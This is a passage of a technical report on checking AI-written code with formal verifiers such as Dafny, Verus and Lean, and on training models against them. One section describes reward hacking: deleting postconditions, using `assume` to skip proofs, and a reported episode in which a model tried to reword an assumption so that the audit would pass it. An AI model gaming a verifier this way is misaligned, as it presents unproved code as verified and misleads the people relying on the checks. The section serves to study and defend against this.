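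DeepSeek-V4-Pro's AUC was only 0.62 on false positives from its own programs. Another strong model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, did not do clearly better on the same programs, so leniency towards its own work is not the obvious explanation. Mistakes by stronger models may be harder to see in the code. This finding is tentative because it comes from only two judges and one benchmark, but it suggests that a learned judge is least able to make up for weak tests when a strong model wrote the program.

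## Compilers and proof checkers as external verifiers

Compilers and proof checkers, like learned scorers, evaluate a program without running it. But they apply fixed rules, and their results cover every run of the program, while a test suite covers only the inputs it contains. How much a pass shows about the program depends on the tool.

### What a pass guarantees

A parser checks only that the text follows the grammar of the language. A type checker verifies that each operation receives values of a suitable type, and a compiler for a statically typed language normally does both. A static analyser looks for particular faults, such as reading past the end of a list. Some analysers can prove that a fault never occurs, while others only search for suspicious patterns, so a pass from the second kind is much weaker evidence that the fault is absent.

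A program verifier checks a whole program against a formal specification. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks a proof written by a person or a model, and the proof can concern almost any property that can be stated mathematically.

The table orders the tools from the weakest guarantee to the strongest. For each tool, the last column gives a mistake in the `middle` function that it can catch and the tools above it cannot. The exception is the proof assistant, which catches the same mistake as the program verifier but requires the user to trust less software.

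| Tool | What a pass guarantees | Mistake in `middle` |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | The text is valid code | A missing bracket |
| Type checker | Values fit the declared types | `/` in place of `//`, if the function must return an integer |
| Static analyser | At best, certain faults never occur | Returning `len(a)`, which is past the end of the list |
| Program verifier | The program meets its specification for every permitted input | `len(a) // 2` |
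| Proof assistant | The same, with a small program checking every step of the proof | `len(a) // 2` |

The stronger tools take more work to use. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes proof assistants as the most powerful and trustworthy formal tools, but notes that even experts find writing proofs slow and error-prone.

### A strong and a weak specification

In Dafny, the specification and the correct program for `middle` could look like this:

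```
method Middle(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures 0 <= m < a.Length
  ensures 0 <= (a.Length - 1 - m) - m <= 1
{
  m := (a.Length - 1) / 2;
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition that limits inputs to non-empty lists. The `ensures` lines are postconditions that the result must satisfy. The first restricts *m* to valid indices, and the second allows at most one more element after *m* than before it.

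Dafny turns the postconditions into proof obligations, logical statements that must hold for every list length *n* ≥ 1. It passes them to an SMT solver, which searches for values that would make a statement false. Here *n* − 1 − 2*m* is the remainder when *n* − 1 is divided by 2, which is always 0 or 1, so no such values exist and Dafny accepts the code. It rejects the near-miss, `a.Length / 2`.

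Now suppose the author leaves out the last `ensures` line. The specification then requires only a valid index, and this program satisfies it:

```
{
  m := 0;
}
```

The proof is valid, but the program is useless, and even the three tests from the start of this report would reject it because they expect 1 for `[1, 4, 9]`. A precondition can also hide an error. Adding `requires a.Length % 2 == 1` limits the task to odd-length lists, where `a.Length / 2` is correct, so the near-miss passes.

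### When a correct program fails

A failure is harder to interpret than a pass. This version of the program finds the middle by counting upwards:

```
{
  m := 0;
  while 2 * m + 2 < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= 2 * m < a.Length
  {
    m := m + 1;
  }
}
```

The `invariant` line states a fact that holds before the loop and after every pass through it. It doesn't affect what the program does, but Dafny uses it, along with the fact that the loop condition has become false, to reason about the loop's result. Without the invariant, the proof can't rule out *m* = 1,000 for a list of four elements, so Dafny rejects a correct program.

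Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that users often have to supply such annotations, and that most software developers have never learned the logic behind them. A solver can also run out of time. A rejection may therefore mean that the program is wrong, or only that nobody has found a proof yet. Showing that the program is wrong requires an input on which it fails or a proof that such an input exists.

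Success rates on verification benchmarks mostly measure how well models find proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (September 2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the error messages from earlier ones. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These rates do not mean that Lean's checker is less accurate than Dafny's. The rates are also not a fair comparison of the languages, because 4,006 of the 6,368 Lean tasks came from a collection with no counterpart in the other two.

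These results are also old. Bursuc and colleagues report that the success rate on the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct rose from 68% to 96% in one year.

### Why a pass needs no calibration

Suppose a share *b* of the candidates is correct, and a judge accepts a share *t* of the correct programs and a share *f* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted programs that are correct is

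```
b · t / (b · t + (1 - b) · f)
```

For the learned verifier in *SWE-Critix*, this share would fall to 37% if only a fifth of the candidates were correct. With a sound proof checker, *f* is 0 and every accepted program meets the specification, regardless of the base rate or how many correct programs the checker rejects.

Generating more candidates is therefore safe. If 20% of candidates are correct and a model can prove half of those correct, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^N for N independent attempts. That is 57% for 8 candidates and 97% for 32, and keeps rising with N. With a learned scorer, extra candidates can eventually lower the success rate.

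The model that writes the proof does not have to be reliable. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a hallucinated proof does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

### What the user still has to trust

A proof guarantees only what its specification requires. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports this from practice, where most of the human time went into making Claude's definitions readable enough for people to check, not into the proofs.

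The user must also trust the checker. *Agora* (2024) notes that a program verifier depends on its own code and on an SMT solver, and that even well-tested solvers have many bugs. A proof assistant requires less trust because a small program, the kernel, checks every step. Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past such a checker.

Third, users must trust the model of the language, a mathematical description of what each instruction does. Dafny's `int` has no upper limit, so a Dafny proof that `(lo + hi) / 2` lies between array positions `lo` and `hi` does not rule out overflow in Java. Verus uses Rust's fixed-size integers and requires a proof that the sum cannot overflow.

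Software outside the model can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program verified in Lean. The runs found no memory errors in the program itself but did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including one in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. Keles (2026) similarly warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things when they call a system "formally verified".

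### Training a model against a verifier

A policy rewarded for passing a verifier can earn rewards by exploiting these gaps. It could delete a postcondition or use a command such as Dafny's `assume`, which makes the verifier accept a statement without proof. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* describes a reward designed to prevent both.

In each training episode, the model receives a fixed specification and has up to 20 turns to write a program and its proof. It can run the verifier, see which obligations failed and revise its work. The reward depends partly on the weighted share of obligations it has proved, with postconditions weighted 1, preconditions and safety checks 0.5, and loop invariants and termination 0.25. The training software counts the obligations before the episode starts, so the model cannot increase its reward by adding trivial ones.

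A complete proof earns a bonus of 2 points. Changing the specification forfeits the bonus and incurs a penalty of 1 point, and assuming something that needs proof forfeits it and incurs a penalty of 3. The table applies these rules to `middle`, counting its two postconditions as the only obligations.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct program with a complete proof | 3 |
| Near-miss that meets one of the two postconditions | 0.5 |
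| `m := 0`, with the last postcondition deleted | 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Any program that assumes the postconditions | −2 |

An audit enforces the penalties in two steps. It first compares the specification in the submitted program with the original, ignoring layout and comments, and rejects any added, missing or altered clause. It then searches for commands that skip a proof, ignoring any that the task's author used. This step catches only commands on its list.

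In one episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The model recognised this and added an assumption, and the verifier reported that every obligation had been met. The audit penalised the submission, and the model then considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass. Such attempts became rare during training. But the audit only checks that the specification is unchanged, so it would not detect a postcondition that the author forgot to include.

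The table shows how often a 35-billion-parameter model produced a verified program on tasks outside its training set. The last three benchmarks were not used in training.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Dafny | 66.1% | 93.5% |
| SWE-Proof | Nagini, for Python | 56.3% | 100% |
| HumanEval-Dafny | Dafny | 67.9% | 92.4% |
| HumanEval-Nagini | Nagini | 40.7% | 54.4% |
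| HumanEval-Verus | Verus, for Rust | 17.2% | 36.6% |

The model improved on Verus by 18 programs out of 93, even though its training included neither Rust nor Verus. When it only had to add proofs to existing Rust programs, its success rate rose from 9.5% to 13.1%, a gain of three programs out of 84, which could be chance. The figures after training are probably somewhat high because the researchers chose the version of the model that did best on the test tasks.

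A pass/fail reward raised the DafnyBench result to 71.0%, while the graded reward raised it to 93.5%. The graded reward counts proved obligations, so it can still distinguish between attempts when all of them fail. But on the task of adding proofs to existing programs, the two rewards were almost tied, at 75.2% and 76.7%. A graded reward also did not help in the earlier experiment with test pass rates, so its benefit depends on the task.

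### Specifications for real repositories

DafnyBench consists mostly of small programs written with verification in mind. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) extends the approach to real projects, with a formal specification and a verified solution for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. In one issue, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram, and the specification requires the plot's limits to fit tightly around all the points.

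Verifying every function that a repair calls would take too much work. Ma and colleagues therefore describe each unchanged function with an axiom, a statement the proof assumes without proving. They test the axioms by running the real functions on many inputs. They also confirm that the original faulty code fails verification and that small changes to the correct solution usually make it fail too.

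The verified solution and the repository patch are separate programs. Two of the three verification systems use Lean, and the third uses a restricted form of Python. Ma and colleagues compare the reference solution with the repaired repository code on at least 100,000 inputs, and language models check that the two correspond. The process therefore still relies on a learned judge, and the proof alone does not guarantee that the patch works.

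They then tested Claude Opus 4.8 with different kinds of help. The ranges in the table cover the three verification systems.

| What the agent received | Patches that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue and the repository | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |
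| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

A correct specification helped considerably, but asking the agent to write its own did not. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by language models. The most common fault was that the specification covered only some of the required behaviour, as the weak specification for `middle` did.

The hidden tests also missed many errors. For each patch that passed, a language model tried to write a test that the patch failed and the project's own repair passed. After this audit, only 58.2% of the 500 tasks still had an acceptable patch, so nearly a third of the patches that had passed were rejected. Some of the rejected patches may be valid repairs that differ from the project's choice on a point the issue did not specify.

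Ma and colleagues conclude that a specification has to be formal to close this gap. With formal specifications, 93.6% to 95.0% of the solutions also passed verification, while 80.0% of the patches based on English specifications passed the audit. But the two groups underwent different checks, and the agents with English specifications had no verifier. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the difference comes from the formal language itself.

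### From one kernel to 123 libraries

For decades, proofs took so much work that only a few important programs were verified. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs for compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote them in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and the work took a few weeks.

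The team based its specifications on fuzz tests that all the libraries already had. These tests run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. The team turned the expected result of each test into a statement about every possible input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the test program must finish normally for any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs against a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor running a single thread.

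This is a much weaker property than the one proved for seL4, which is that the kernel does what its specification requires. A `middle` function that always returns 0 never crashes, so it could pass such a check. The proofs are still valuable because memory errors are a major source of security holes, and the work uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The work also shows that proof length is no longer a serious obstacle for this kind of property.

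### Unfamiliar languages and libraries

A proof checker's verdict, unlike a learned scorer's, remains as reliable in a new language or a private codebase. Verus applies the same rules to a new Rust function as to one from a textbook, regardless of how much Rust any model was trained on.

The necessary tool, specification or proof may not exist. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that older languages such as COBOL may lack a precise mathematical description and the tools to reason with it. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the widely used x86 processors are notably harder to model than RISC-V. His team announced what it believes to be the first published proof covering a complete Linux program of a common type on x86.

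Preconditions and postconditions cannot describe some changes, such as renaming or moving code. When Ma and colleagues applied their method to 266 larger Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, it failed on 22 of them with all three verification systems. Most of those 22 patches only renamed or moved code.

Models also find proofs less often with some tools than with others. The model trained on DafnyBench verified 92.4% of the HumanEval tasks in Dafny and 36.6% in Verus, a verifier for Rust. The task sets differ somewhat, but a team working in Rust should expect more correct programs to remain unproved. Failed proofs take up time and leave programs unverified, whereas a learned scorer's errors in an unfamiliar language can lead it to accept incorrect programs.

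Wrong programs can still pass when they call a library, because a proof about such code usually relies on axioms about how the library behaves, which may be wrong. For example, an axiom might state that pandas converts dates to nanoseconds, which is no longer the default in pandas 3.0. A verifier could then accept the earlier program that divides by a billion, even though its answer would now be a thousand times too small. Testing the axiom against the real function would catch the error if the test used the project's version of pandas.
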